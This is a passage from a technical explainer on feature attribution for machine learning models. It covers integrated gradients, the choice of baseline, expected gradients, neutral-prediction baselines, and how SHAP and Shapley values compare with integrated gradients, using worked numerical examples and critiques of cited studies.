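A direct way to check the individual attributions is to double the number of steps and see how much each attribution changes. With right endpoints, this takes only m extra gradient calls because the finer grid includes the old points. The study of porous crystals counts an attribution as stable if it changes by no more than 5%, plus a small fixed allowance for values near zero.

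For x₁² − x₂², doubling the number of right endpoints from 10 to 20 changes the first attribution from 1.1 to 1.05 and the second from −1.1 to −1.05. Each changes by just under 5% of its new value, so the attributions pass a 5% tolerance, but they are still 5% too large in magnitude. When doubling halves the error, the remaining error is as large as the change, so a user who wants 1% accuracy should require changes of no more than 1%. The user can also subtract the change once more, which gives the exact answer here, since 1.05 − 0.05 = 1.

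*GNN-VIEW* instead measures the correlation between the attributions before and after doubling. This works for comparing patterns on a map, but correlation does not detect an error that scales all attributions by the same factor. In the example, the correlation is exactly 1 even though both sets of attributions are wrong.

Doubling the number of steps can also miss a steep rise. Let s be the function from the last column of the table, and take F = s(x₁) − s(x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The correct attributions are 1 and −1, but the computed ones are 0 and 0 with either 10 or 20 right endpoints, because neither grid has a point between 0.6 and 0.65, where s rises. The gap is zero both times, so it doesn't reveal the error. Plotting the output along the path doesn't reveal it either, because the two rises cancel and the curve is flat.

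Using a second rule gives some protection because it samples different points. Twenty midpoints include 0.625, which falls on the rise, and give attributions of about 1.67 and −1.67. These are also wrong, but their disagreement with the endpoint results shows that the grid is too coarse. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method would be certain to find the rise, because it locates the bends instead of sampling between them. According to Swain and Singhi, it needs about 14,000 gradient computations per image for large models. It does not work for networks with operations that are not piecewise linear, such as attention.

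## The baseline: what the prediction is compared with

An attribution explains why a model gave one output rather than another, and the choice of baseline determines that other output. The driver from the first example, with 12,000 miles and two claims, pays 740 dollars. It is correct to attribute 40 dollars of that price to mileage if the baseline driver covers 10,000 miles, and 240 dollars if the baseline driver covers none.

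The same thing happens with the product x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Output difference | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With a baseline of (1, 1), x₂ rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2, which is the average gradient for x₁. Since x₁ moves a distance of 1, its contribution is 2. The gradient for x₂ averages 1.5 over a distance of 2, so its contribution is 3. With a baseline of (2, 0), only x₂ moves, so it receives credit for the entire change in the output.

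All three attributions are complete, so we can't use completeness to choose among them. The baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) have the same output, so their attributions have the same sum, but the individual feature contributions differ.

### Features that match the baseline

A feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, whatever its gradient, because the gradient is multiplied by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. Any other monotone path also gives zero, since the feature's value stays constant along the path. Features close to their baseline values also tend to get small attributions, because an attribution cannot exceed, in magnitude, the feature's distance from its baseline times the largest gradient on the path.

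*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, illustrates this blind spot with a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were 0, which would be fatal, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline would attribute none of the high predicted risk to blood sugar.

When a feature's value is abnormal but less extreme than the baseline, its attribution can have a misleading sign. Suppose the risk score rises by 1 for every 10 mg/dL that blood sugar falls below 90. A patient at 40 then scores 5, while a level of 0 would score 9. Blood sugar contributes −4 with a baseline of 0, as if it were protecting the patient, but +5 with a baseline of 90. The −4 is correct as a comparison with someone whose blood sugar is 0, but that comparison isn't useful to a doctor.

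In images, a black baseline gives black pixels no attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues show a photograph of a killer whale that the network Inception V4 classified correctly, but the attributions did not highlight the black parts of the whale. Choosing another colour moves the problem to pixels of that colour, so a white baseline gives white pixels no attribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the baseline to represent the absence of a cause, so one can argue that a feature at its baseline value should get no credit. If two drivers have the same mileage, mileage cannot explain why one pays more. The contributions also have a fixed total, so any credit given to mileage would have to be subtracted from the other features' contributions.

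The opposing argument is that someone who asks why a network recognised a whale wants to know which pixels the network relies on. Painting the whale's black back grey might well change the output, yet with a black baseline those pixels get a contribution of zero, the same as an irrelevant patch of sky would. The reader cannot tell from a zero whether a feature had no influence or did not differ from the baseline.

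The defenders are right about the formula, since a feature that does not change cannot account for a change. The problem is that one number stands for both "black" and "missing". In a count of past claims, zero means there are none. But brightness and blood sugar have no value that means "absent", so any number the user picks is also an ordinary measurement. Cooperative game theory avoids this problem because a player can stay out of a coalition, whereas most models need a value for every feature.

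### Ways to represent a missing pixel

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several baselines for images, each based on a different assumption about what a missing pixel looks like. The last column of this table gives the distance xᵢ − x'ᵢ for a black pixel in the middle of a large black patch, on a scale where black is 0, white is 1 and the average brightness is 0.45.

| Baseline | Assumed value of a missing pixel | Distance for the black pixel |
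|---|---|---|
| Black image | Black | 0 |
| Mean image | The average brightness | −0.45 |
| Blurred copy | An average of the surrounding pixels | 0 |
| Most distant image | The opposite end of the brightness range | −1 |
| Uniform noise | Any brightness, with equal probability | Between −1 and 0 |
| Gaussian noise | The true brightness plus a random error | Between −1 and 0, small if the noise is weak |
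| Training image | The brightness in some other photograph | Between −1 and 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues favour a black image as the baseline because it contains no objects. They acknowledge that a noise image contains none either, but suggest that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. A black image is an all-zero baseline, which is often harder to defend outside photography. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, point out that the activity of a resting brain is rarely zero, so a scan full of zeros does not represent rest. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data were prepared. Many models receive standardised features, for which zero is the average, so an all-zero baseline for an insurance model with such features represents an average customer rather than a driver with no miles and no claims.

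A mean baseline represents a missing feature with a typical value. However, an input made of averages may resemble nothing in the data. The average customer may have 0.3 past claims, and averaging many photographs produces a grey blur. A nonlinear model's output for the average input also usually differs from its average output.

A blurred baseline removes detail but keeps the broad layout of the picture. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, who had used blur to delete parts of an image, and they like it because it matches how people think of missing visual information. But it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Inside an evenly coloured patch wider than the blur, the blurred pixel equals the original and gets no attribution. This happens in smooth areas of every colour, including the middle of the whale's back.

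One can remove the blind spot by setting each baseline pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from that pixel's value in the photograph. A pixel at 0.2 gets a baseline of 1, and a pixel at 0.7 gets a baseline of 0, so every pixel differs from its baseline by at least half the range. But this baseline is a two-tone negative of the photograph and still contains a great deal of information about it. The attributions then explain why the network responds differently to the photograph and its negative, which few users want to know.

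Uniform noise has no such link to the photograph, but some of its pixels will happen to be close in value to the photograph's, and those pixels will get almost no attribution. This leaves small gaps in the attribution map, which move when the noise is drawn again.

Sturmfels and colleagues make one baseline by adding Gaussian noise to the photograph itself. This is an odd choice of baseline. The noise raises and lowers each feature equally often, so in a linear model every feature's attribution averages zero over many draws, provided no values are clipped to the valid range. In a nonlinear model with weak noise, the average reflects the function's curvature instead of its slope.

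Sturmfels and colleagues describe this baseline as quite similar to SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The version of SmoothGrad they mean multiplies each gradient by the noisy pixel value, while integrated gradients multiplies it by the noise alone. In a linear model, this version of SmoothGrad therefore averages to gradient times input, while integrated gradients with the noisy baselines averages to zero.

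### Why a near-zero score is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. The output difference is then almost the same as the output, so we can read the attributions as shares of the prediction. For example, if a network gives "elephant" a probability of 0.97 for an image and 0.001 for the baseline, the pixels' attributions add up to 0.969, almost the full prediction.

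But many unsuitable baselines also score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an adversarial image, which is altered slightly to manipulate a network's output. For instance, someone could alter a photograph of a microscope until its elephant score is zero. If this were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope and the alterations.

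An even worse baseline would be the elephant photograph itself, perturbed just enough to bring its elephant score down to zero. Every pixel would differ only slightly between the two images, but the attributions would still have to add up to the whole score. They would show where the photograph was perturbed, but little about how the network normally recognises elephants.

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal". The score can be measured, but this condition depends on a person's judgement about what counts as signal. That judgement is fairly easy for a photograph of an elephant but much harder for a blood test.

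### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is convincing, one can average the attributions over many. Expected gradients, a method introduced by Erion and colleagues, draws baselines from a distribution D, such as the training data, and takes the mean of their integrated gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x, x')], with x' drawn from D

Here IGᵢ(x, x') is the integrated gradient of feature i for the baseline x', and E denotes the average over baselines. Lelièvre and Chen derive the sum of these attributions. The sum of several averages is the average of the sum, so

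Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = E[Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x')]

Completeness holds for each baseline separately, which means that the expression in brackets equals F(x) − F(x'). The output at the input is the same for every baseline, so

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(x')]

The contributions therefore add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. For the product at (2, 3), suppose the three baselines in the first table are equally likely. The contributions of x₁ average 5/3 and those of x₂ average 4, a total of 17/3. The product's output is 6 and the baseline outputs of 0, 1 and 0 average 1/3, so the difference is also 17/3.

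Computing a full integral for every baseline would take many gradient calls. But the integral is itself an average, over positions on the path, so a program can estimate both averages at once. For each sample, it draws one baseline x' and one random position α between 0 and 1, and computes

(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ

Averaging over k samples gives an estimate of expected gradients and takes k gradient calls. With few samples, the sum can differ from its target because the sampled baselines are unrepresentative or because the path is poorly approximated.

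Averaging over baselines weakens the blind spot but does not remove it. A black pixel gets zero attribution when the baseline is a training image that is also black at that position, but it can get attribution from the other images. In a linear model, each feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the average baseline value, so mileage gets zero attribution for a driver with average mileage. This is easier to accept than a zero for a fatal blood sugar level, because people rarely expect an ordinary value to explain an unusual prediction.

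With training data as baselines, each path also starts from an input that could really occur, but the points further along are mixtures of two inputs. An equal blend of a goldfinch photo and a fire engine photo is no more realistic than a darkened photo of a goldfinch.

The user still has to choose the distribution, just as SHAP users have to choose background data. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) gives examples of how the purpose of the explanation can determine this choice. To explain why a bank rejected a loan application, the user would draw baselines from accepted applications. To explain why a newborn girl's predicted adult height is unusual for a girl, the user would draw them from other girls. An insurer that wants to explain a surcharge could compare the driver with customers who pay the standard rate.

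### Inputs with a neutral prediction

When there is no obvious comparison group, Hentschel proposes comparing the prediction with a neutral one, the best guess one could make knowing nothing about the case. For a house price, this is the average price, and for a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the data, converted into logits. An attribution then explains how the details of the case move the model's output away from that guess.

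In a nonlinear model, many inputs can give the neutral output. A large house in a poor area and a small one in an expensive area may both get the average price. Hentschel's method finds inputs in the data whose predictions are close to neutral, and gives more weight to those that are closer. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that the weighted average of the predictions is exactly neutral, and uses them to average the integrated gradients calculated using these inputs as baselines. The resulting contributions add up to the prediction minus the neutral prediction.

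A small example in the paper shows how this differs from the alternatives. The model is F = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, and both features follow independent standard normal distributions. The average input is (0, 0), with an output of 1, but the average output is 2. For the input (3, 1), whose output is 5, the attributions are:

| Baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 3 | 1 | 4 |
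| All inputs (expected gradients) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Inputs with a neutral prediction | 2.44 | 0.56 | 3 |

Using the average input as the baseline gives a different total because the model's output for it is 1 below the average output. Expected gradients and the neutral baselines divide the same total differently. Inputs with an output of exactly 2 tend to have a higher x₂ than usual, so an x₂ of 1 differs less from theirs and gets a smaller attribution.

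Hentschel calls the first result a "wrong gap" and the second a wrong allocation. The first label is fair if the aim is to explain the distance from the average prediction. The second is fair only if the neutral inputs are the right comparison, which is the point in dispute. Expected gradients compares a case with a randomly chosen one, which is also a reasonable comparison. A customer who asks why her premium is above average probably does not care whether the customers she is compared with all have average premiums.

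The idea is also less natural for classifiers. For an image of a digit to be neutral, the network would have to score all ten digits about equally. A network that classifies 98% of images correctly, like Hentschel's, probably gives few images such even scores. The baselines may then consist mostly of clear digits whose logits average out to neutral, which is similar to drawing digits at random.

When a regulator or an auditor needs to see a single baseline, Hentschel suggests the neutral input closest to the average one. The contributions still add up to the right total, but the baseline may be a combination of features that never occurs in the data.

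### Tests on photographs

Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 had classified correctly. They removed pixels in order of attribution and measured how quickly the logit of the correct class fell. A faster fall counted as better. They replaced the removed pixels with the mean in one version of the test and with blurred pixels in another.

Training images and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test also replaced pixels with blur. This suggests that a baseline scores better when it represents missing pixels the same way the test does. Sturmfels and colleagues wonder whether uniform noise would also score better if the test replaced pixels with noise.

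Neighbouring pixels often have similar values, so removing them one at a time may not remove much information. The researchers therefore also removed a whole box around the centre of mass of the attributions. All the baselines performed about equally well in this test, and only slightly better than random attributions. This is probably because most photographs have their subject near the middle, where the centre of mass of random attributions also falls.

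The results don't establish a ranking of baselines, for three reasons. Each method used 500 samples, which puts averages over many baselines at a disadvantage because they converge more slowly. The researchers chose the amounts of blur and Gaussian noise somewhat arbitrarily. And, as in any removal test, the logit may fall only because the altered photographs are unlike the training data.

Judging the attributions by eye would be no safer. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after adding a patch to the top left corner of each image, with a brightness proportional to the correct digit. The network was more than 99% accurate and relied heavily on the patch. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector looked like the better explanation because it outlined the digits. For a zero the patch was black, so a black baseline would have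 given it no attribution.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) proposed a new path in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* and, in an appendix, tested how much it depends on the baseline. Their method breaks the difference between the photograph and the baseline into components using singular value decomposition, a standard technique for writing a table of numbers as a sum of simpler patterns. The path adds the largest components, which usually contain the broad shapes, before the fine detail.

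The evaluation used 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18. The score, where higher is better, is the network's average confidence as pixels are restored in order of attribution, minus its average confidence as they are removed in the same order.

| Path | Black baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
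| Spectral path | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For ordinary integrated gradients, which follows a straight line, replacing the black baseline with a blurred one nearly doubles the score. Blurred is the best baseline for that path, but the mean is best for Guided IG and black is best for the spectral path. A baseline recommended for one method therefore may not suit another.

The baseline also affects how the paths compare. With a black baseline, which Kim and colleagues use in their main experiments, the spectral path beats the straight line by 0.189. With a blurred baseline its lead is only 0.010, and with the mean baseline Guided IG comes first. Changing the baseline while keeping the straight line gives much of the apparent benefit of a better path.

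The spectral path may cope well with a black baseline partly because it is not monotone. In a two-by-two image where three pixels differ from the baseline by 1 and the fourth matches it, the paper's settings make the fourth pixel brighten to about 0.4 along the path and then return to 0. That pixel can therefore get an attribution, which lets the method avoid the blind spot. However, a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input can then receive attribution that would otherwise go to the features that differ.

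The three pixels that change by the same amount also move at different speeds. This breaks the symmetry axiom, although Kim and colleagues write that their method keeps all the axiomatic guarantees of integrated gradients. Their proof of symmetry covers rearrangements of the whole image, such as reflections, but not swaps of two arbitrary pixels.

### Agreement on average, disagreement in single cases

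The choice of baseline seems to matter less when researchers average attributions over a whole dataset. Hentschel trained a network on 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits, computed attributions for 540 test images, and averaged the absolute attribution of each pixel over all the images. The averages for the mean image, expected gradients and the neutral baselines had correlations of about 0.99 with one another. The averages for the black image had correlations of about 0.75 with the other three.

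Agreement was much lower for individual images. Expected gradients gave the same most important pixel as the neutral baselines in only 55% of the images, and the mean image did so in 59%. The black image typically shared just two or three of its top five pixels with the neutral baselines, while the mean image and expected gradients shared about four.

House prices in Ames, Iowa, showed a milder version of the same pattern. The network predicted the logarithm of the price. The average importance of the features was nearly identical for all the baselines, with correlations above 0.99, but the most important feature changed with the baseline for 17% to 20% of the houses. The neutral prediction corresponds to a price of about 165,000 dollars, while a house with average features gets a prediction of about 155,000, so the contributions add up to a different total when the mean baseline is used.

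Hentschel's method took 1.5 seconds for 1,000 houses and expected gradients took 18.7 seconds, mostly because his method used 123 baselines and expected gradients used 1,000. In the digit experiment, where he measured the variation between baselines, expected gradients needed only about 8% more baselines to reach the same precision, so a smaller random sample might have worked nearly as well for the houses.

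The difference between averages and single cases also matters when interpreting *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*. Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network to recognise depression from electrical activity recorded at 19 points on the scalp in 70 patients and 70 healthy people. The network classified about 91% of them correctly. When they ranked the 19 recording points by integrated gradients under two kinds of baseline, the rankings stayed much the same.

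The researchers produced these rankings by averaging absolute attributions over time, over the segments of each recording, over people and over five trained networks. Hentschel's results suggest that rankings of this kind can agree closely even when explanations for individual people do not. The paper is also inconsistent about which baselines it compared. The description of the method lists an all-zero signal and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, but the results refer to an all-zero signal and "subject-specific local baselines". The finding is therefore weak evidence that integrated gradients is insensitive to the baseline, and it doesn't show whether the choice of baseline changes the explanation for a particular patient.

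### A proposal to ignore the baseline's output

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that researchers pay too little attention to what they are comparing. They propose choosing the baseline without looking at its score. The baseline can be any image, such as a second photograph that the user wants to compare with the first, and the default is a black image. The attributions then explain the difference between the model's outputs for the two images.

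Their main argument concerns object detectors, which name each object and draw a box around it. They ran a detector called DETR on a black image and found that it still returned boxes and class scores. The coordinates of such a box need not be close to zero. If the left edge of a box is at 120 pixels for the photograph and at 200 for the black image, the contributions have to add up to −80. Requiring the black image's output to be near zero would rule out this explanation, although nothing is wrong with it.

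Cui and Fan are right that the model's output at the baseline need not be near zero. Completeness holds for every baseline, and an output near zero only makes the total easier to describe. Models of premiums and house prices also rarely have a sensible baseline with an output of zero. The baseline output is still worth reporting, because without it the reader does not know which difference the attributions explain. Cui and Fan do this well, printing the output difference, the sum of the attributions and the error below each of their examples.

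Their case for the black default is weaker. They argue that people and models both understand images through pixel values, whose implicit reference is zero. But zero means black only because image files store brightness. If the files stored darkness, zero would mean white, and the same argument would favour a white baseline. The argument also doesn't address the problem with the black parts of the whale.

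Cui and Fan also propose judging explanations by their "attribution error", which is the completeness gap. This measure cannot help choose a baseline, because for a well-behaved model the gap shrinks to zero for every baseline as the number of steps grows. For example, all three attributions of the product at the start of this section have a gap of exactly zero. Cui and Fan's experiments do not test the choice either, since they all use a black image as the baseline.

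The experiments show that the integral can be hard to compute. On 1,194 photographs, Cui and Fan attributed DETR's class probabilities to the outputs of two of its internal stages. They approximated the integral with 256 steps, then used 2,000 for the photographs where the first attempt missed the output difference by more than half. The error was still 0.27 for the earlier stage, compared with 0.03 for the later one. Their explanation is that less nonlinear computation remains after the later stage.

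These experiments also required a baseline for each internal stage. Cui and Fan run the black image through the first part of the network and use the values that come out, so the comparison is still between two images. The obvious alternative, setting all of a stage's values to zero, might give values that no image produces.

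## SHAP's local accuracy compared with completeness

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Like integrated gradients, SHAP divides a fixed total among the features. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, which is the same equation as completeness when both methods start from the same reference output. The methods differ in how they divide the total, and SHAP also needs a rule for what it means to leave a feature out.

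### The Shapley value

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The players join one at a time, and each receives the change in the total when they join. This change depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

For a model, the features are the players, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are switched on. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define a version called Baseline Shapley, in which a feature has its input value when it is on and its baseline value when it is off. The firm's spending from the first section, which rose from 4 to 90, has three features and therefore six orders:

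| Order of the changes | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, price, rate | 1 | 55 | 30 | 86 |
| Amount, rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 86 |
| Price, amount, rate | 12 | 44 | 30 | 86 |
| Price, rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 | 86 |
| Rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 | 86 |
| Rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 | 86 |
| Average | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |

Several orders can have the same features ahead of feature i, so the usual formula groups them:

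φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and n! orders in total. When the price changes first, S is empty and the weight is 0! × 2! / 3! = 1/3, which matches the two orders out of six that start with the price.

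### Local accuracy and the base value

Lundberg and Lee describe an explanation as a simple linear model of on/off switches. It has a constant φ₀, called the base value, plus a contribution φᵢ for each feature that is on. They ask for three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value plus all the contributions equals F(x).
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero. For example, a word that does not occur in a text gets no credit.
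- **Consistency:** suppose a model changes so that switching a feature on adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are on. The feature's contribution must then not fall.

The Shapley value is locally accurate because every order starts with all features off and ends with all of them on. The intermediate outputs cancel, as each row of the table shows, leaving v(all) − v(none). Baseline Shapley needs only subtraction to get this result, while integrated gradients needs the fundamental theorem of calculus and therefore a sufficiently regular model. For the model that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, baseline Shapley gives the feature the full 1, but integrated gradients gives it 0.

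Moving the base value to the other side of the equation gives

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = F(x) − φ₀

With a single baseline x', φ₀ is F(x'), and local accuracy is the same as completeness. If the method averages over a distribution of reference inputs, φ₀ is the mean output, and the contributions sum to the same total as in expected gradients. Two attributions with different base values account for different quantities, so one should compare the base values before comparing the contributions.

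The base value is easy to get wrong. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give each contribution as the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, and the base value as the model's constant term. This is locally accurate only if the weighted means sum to zero. Suppose drivers in the insurance model average 10,000 miles and 0.4 claims. For the driver with 12,000 miles and two claims, the contributions are 40 dollars for mileage and 240 for claims. Adding the constant of 200 gives 480 dollars instead of the actual premium of 740. The correct base value is the average premium, 460 dollars.

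The base value also depends on which output the user explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study models that convert a linear score into a probability. For example, a model might compute the score 1 + x₁ + x₂ and convert it using the cumulative normal curve, where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. At the input (0, 0), both features equal their means, so they contribute zero to the score. The probability there is 0.84, but the base value, which is the mean probability over all inputs, is only 0.66 because the curve flattens for high scores. By their formulas, the two features contribute 0.14 and 0.05 to the probability. Any other method with the same base value would also have to distribute the difference of 0.18.

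### Where the two divisions agree

The averages for the firm's spending exactly match the attributions from integrated gradients because spending is a multilinear function. The output of such a function follows a straight line when one feature changes and the others stay fixed.

At a fraction α of the way along the path, each feature equals α times its input value plus 1 − α times its baseline value. In a multilinear function, the gradient for feature i at that point is therefore a weighted average of its gradients at the combinations where every other feature is at either its input or its baseline value. A combination with k of the other features at their input values has weight αᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ. Integrating this weight over α gives k!(n − 1 − k)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses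 this integral to prove the result for products.

The methods also agree on additive functions, where each feature has its own curve and the output is the sum of the curves. Both methods give each feature the change along its own curve, whatever its shape. Linear models belong to both groups. Sun and Sundararajan prove that functions in these two groups, and sums of them, are the only ones on which the methods always agree.

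### Where they differ

The methods give different answers when features interact and at least one of them enters the interaction nonlinearly. All the baselines in this table are (0, 0):

| Function and input | Output difference | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁²x₂ at (2, 3) | 12 | 8 and 4 | 6 and 6 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) | 216 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (5, 1) | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
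| max(x₁, x₂) at (5, 1) | 5 | 5 and 0 | 4.5 and 0.5 |

Baseline Shapley uses the model's output only at the corners, the inputs where each feature takes either its baseline value or its input value. For x₁²x₂, the output is 12 at (2, 3) and zero at every other corner, so the method treats the features as interchangeable and assigns 6 to each. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) points out that the Shapley value also splits the output equally for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂.

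For (x₁ + x₂)³, the corner outputs are 0, 125, 1 and 216. The first feature adds 125 if it changes first and 215 if it changes second, so Baseline Shapley gives it the average, 170. The second feature adds 1 or 91, for an average of 46. Integrated gradients uses the straight line, where both features have the same gradient at every point, averaging 36. Multiplying by the distances of 5 and 1 gives contributions of 180 and 36. These have the same 5:1 ratio as the features' values, as required by the proportionality axiom, which Baseline Shapley violates.

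For the minimum, x₂ is the smaller feature at every point after the start of the path, so its gradient is 1 and the gradient for x₁ is 0. Integrated gradients therefore credits only x₂. For Baseline Shapley, the outputs at (5, 0) and (0, 1) are both 0, so whichever feature changes second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each gets 1/2.

Sundararajan and Najmi give different numbers for this case, 2.5 and −1.5, and interpret them as x₁ pushing the minimum up and x₂ pushing it down. Both the numbers and this interpretation are inconsistent with the corner outputs. The numbers would be correct if switching a feature off removed it from the minimum, so that x₁ alone gave 5 and x₂ alone gave 1. But Baseline Shapley sets the feature to its baseline value of 0, which makes the minimum 0.

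The minimum also shows a weakness of integrated gradients. At (0.99, 1), x₁ is the smaller feature and gets an attribution of 0.99. Raising x₁ to 1.01 makes x₂ the smaller one, and the attribution for x₁ drops to 0, although the output never falls when x₁ rises. This violates demand monotonicity, the axiom that if raising a feature never lowers the output, it must not lower the feature's attribution. Baseline Shapley attributes 0.495 to x₁ before the change and 0.5 after it.

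Sundararajan and Najmi show that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity together with linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality together with the same four axioms and the non-decreasing positivity axiom described earlier. Neither demand monotonicity nor proportionality is obviously right for every model, but a user who varies one feature to see how its attribution responds would want demand monotonicity.

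Lundberg and Lee looked for evidence in people's intuitions by asking 52 participants to divide five dollars among three men. The men had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned one dollar for each correct answer of the best man. The participants' most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with DeepLIFT or another method, LIME. The Shapley value gives the men 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Integrated gradients, which the study did not include, would give all five dollars to the first man. But dividing money can lead people to consider fairness to the runner-up, which may not be what they want from an explanation of a model.

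### From Shapley values to integrated gradients in small steps

Switching features on in smaller steps makes Shapley values approach integrated gradients. Sun and Sundararajan outlined this argument in 2011, and Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to model explanations. They split the change in each of the n features into m equal parts, treat each part as a separate player, and compute Shapley values for the n × m players. A feature's attribution is the sum of its parts' Shapley values.

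Each order of the players is now a walk along a grid from the baseline to the input. With m = 1, each walk follows the edges of a box. As m grows, the grid becomes finer and most random walks stay close to the diagonal, because long runs of steps in a single feature become rare. If the model is smooth, the average over all walks approaches the integral along the diagonal, which is integrated gradients.

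For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the attributions with m parts per feature are exactly 180 − 10/m and 36 + 10/m:

| Parts per feature | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| 100 | 179.9 | 36.1 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 180 | 36 |

The total is 216 in every row. The same kind of limit appears in the theory of games with infinitely many players, where Shapley values on ever finer partitions converge to the Aumann–Shapley value. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that take whole functions as inputs, uses this result to justify training its explainer on grids of several resolutions.

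Baseline Shapley treats a feature as either on or off, which suits a yes/no feature such as whether a driver has a garage. Integrated gradients also evaluates the model at values between no and yes, where nobody has checked its behaviour. Its small steps are more natural for a feature like mileage, which can take every value in between.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

So far, a feature that is off has had its baseline value. SHAP allows other definitions, and Sarpong and Commey consider this often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. There are three common definitions of v(S):

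| Version | Output when only the features in S are on |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The output with all other features at their baseline values |
| Interventional (random baseline) | The average output when the other features take values drawn from a distribution, regardless of the features in S |
| Conditional | The average output over inputs that have the same values as x for the features in S |

The first two versions replace the missing values. The conditional version instead uses the prediction one would make knowing only some of the features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this conditional form, but most of their practical methods assume that the features are independent, in which case the conditional and interventional versions coincide. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, note that two popular algorithms, Kernel SHAP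 and Tree SHAP, typically compute interventional values. The values a user gets may therefore not match the definition in the SHAP paper.

When features are correlated, the conditional version can credit a feature that the model never uses. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, the model computes x₂² and ignores x₁. Almost all the data consist of the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average output is 2.5. The input to explain is (5, 5), a very rare point with an output of 25.

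Knowing x₁ = 5 is enough to identify the rare point. If x₁ comes first in the order, the expected output rises from 2.5 to 25, and x₁ gets 22.5. If it comes second, the point is already known from x₂, and x₁ gets 0. The average for x₁ is 11.25, and x₂ gets the same. With replacement, changing x₁ has no effect on the output, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets all 22.5.

The 11.25 is correct as a description of the data, since knowing x₁ helps to predict the output. But it would mislead an auditor checking which features the model uses. Integrated gradients and both replacement versions assign zero to an unused feature.

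Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven and was very sensitive to how often exact values recur in the data. If a patient shares no values with any other patient, whichever feature comes first in an order identifies the patient and receives the whole difference, so all ten features get the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements is enough to cause this. Averaging over patients with similar values helps, but the results then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

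The conditional version satisfies linearity for a fixed set of features, contrary to their further claim. In their example, they add x₁ to the model and compare the result with attributions for two one-feature models. If both features stay in the calculation throughout, x₂ gets 11.25 for the model x₂², 2 for the model x₁ and 13.25 for their sum, as linearity requires.

### SHAP's uniqueness theorem

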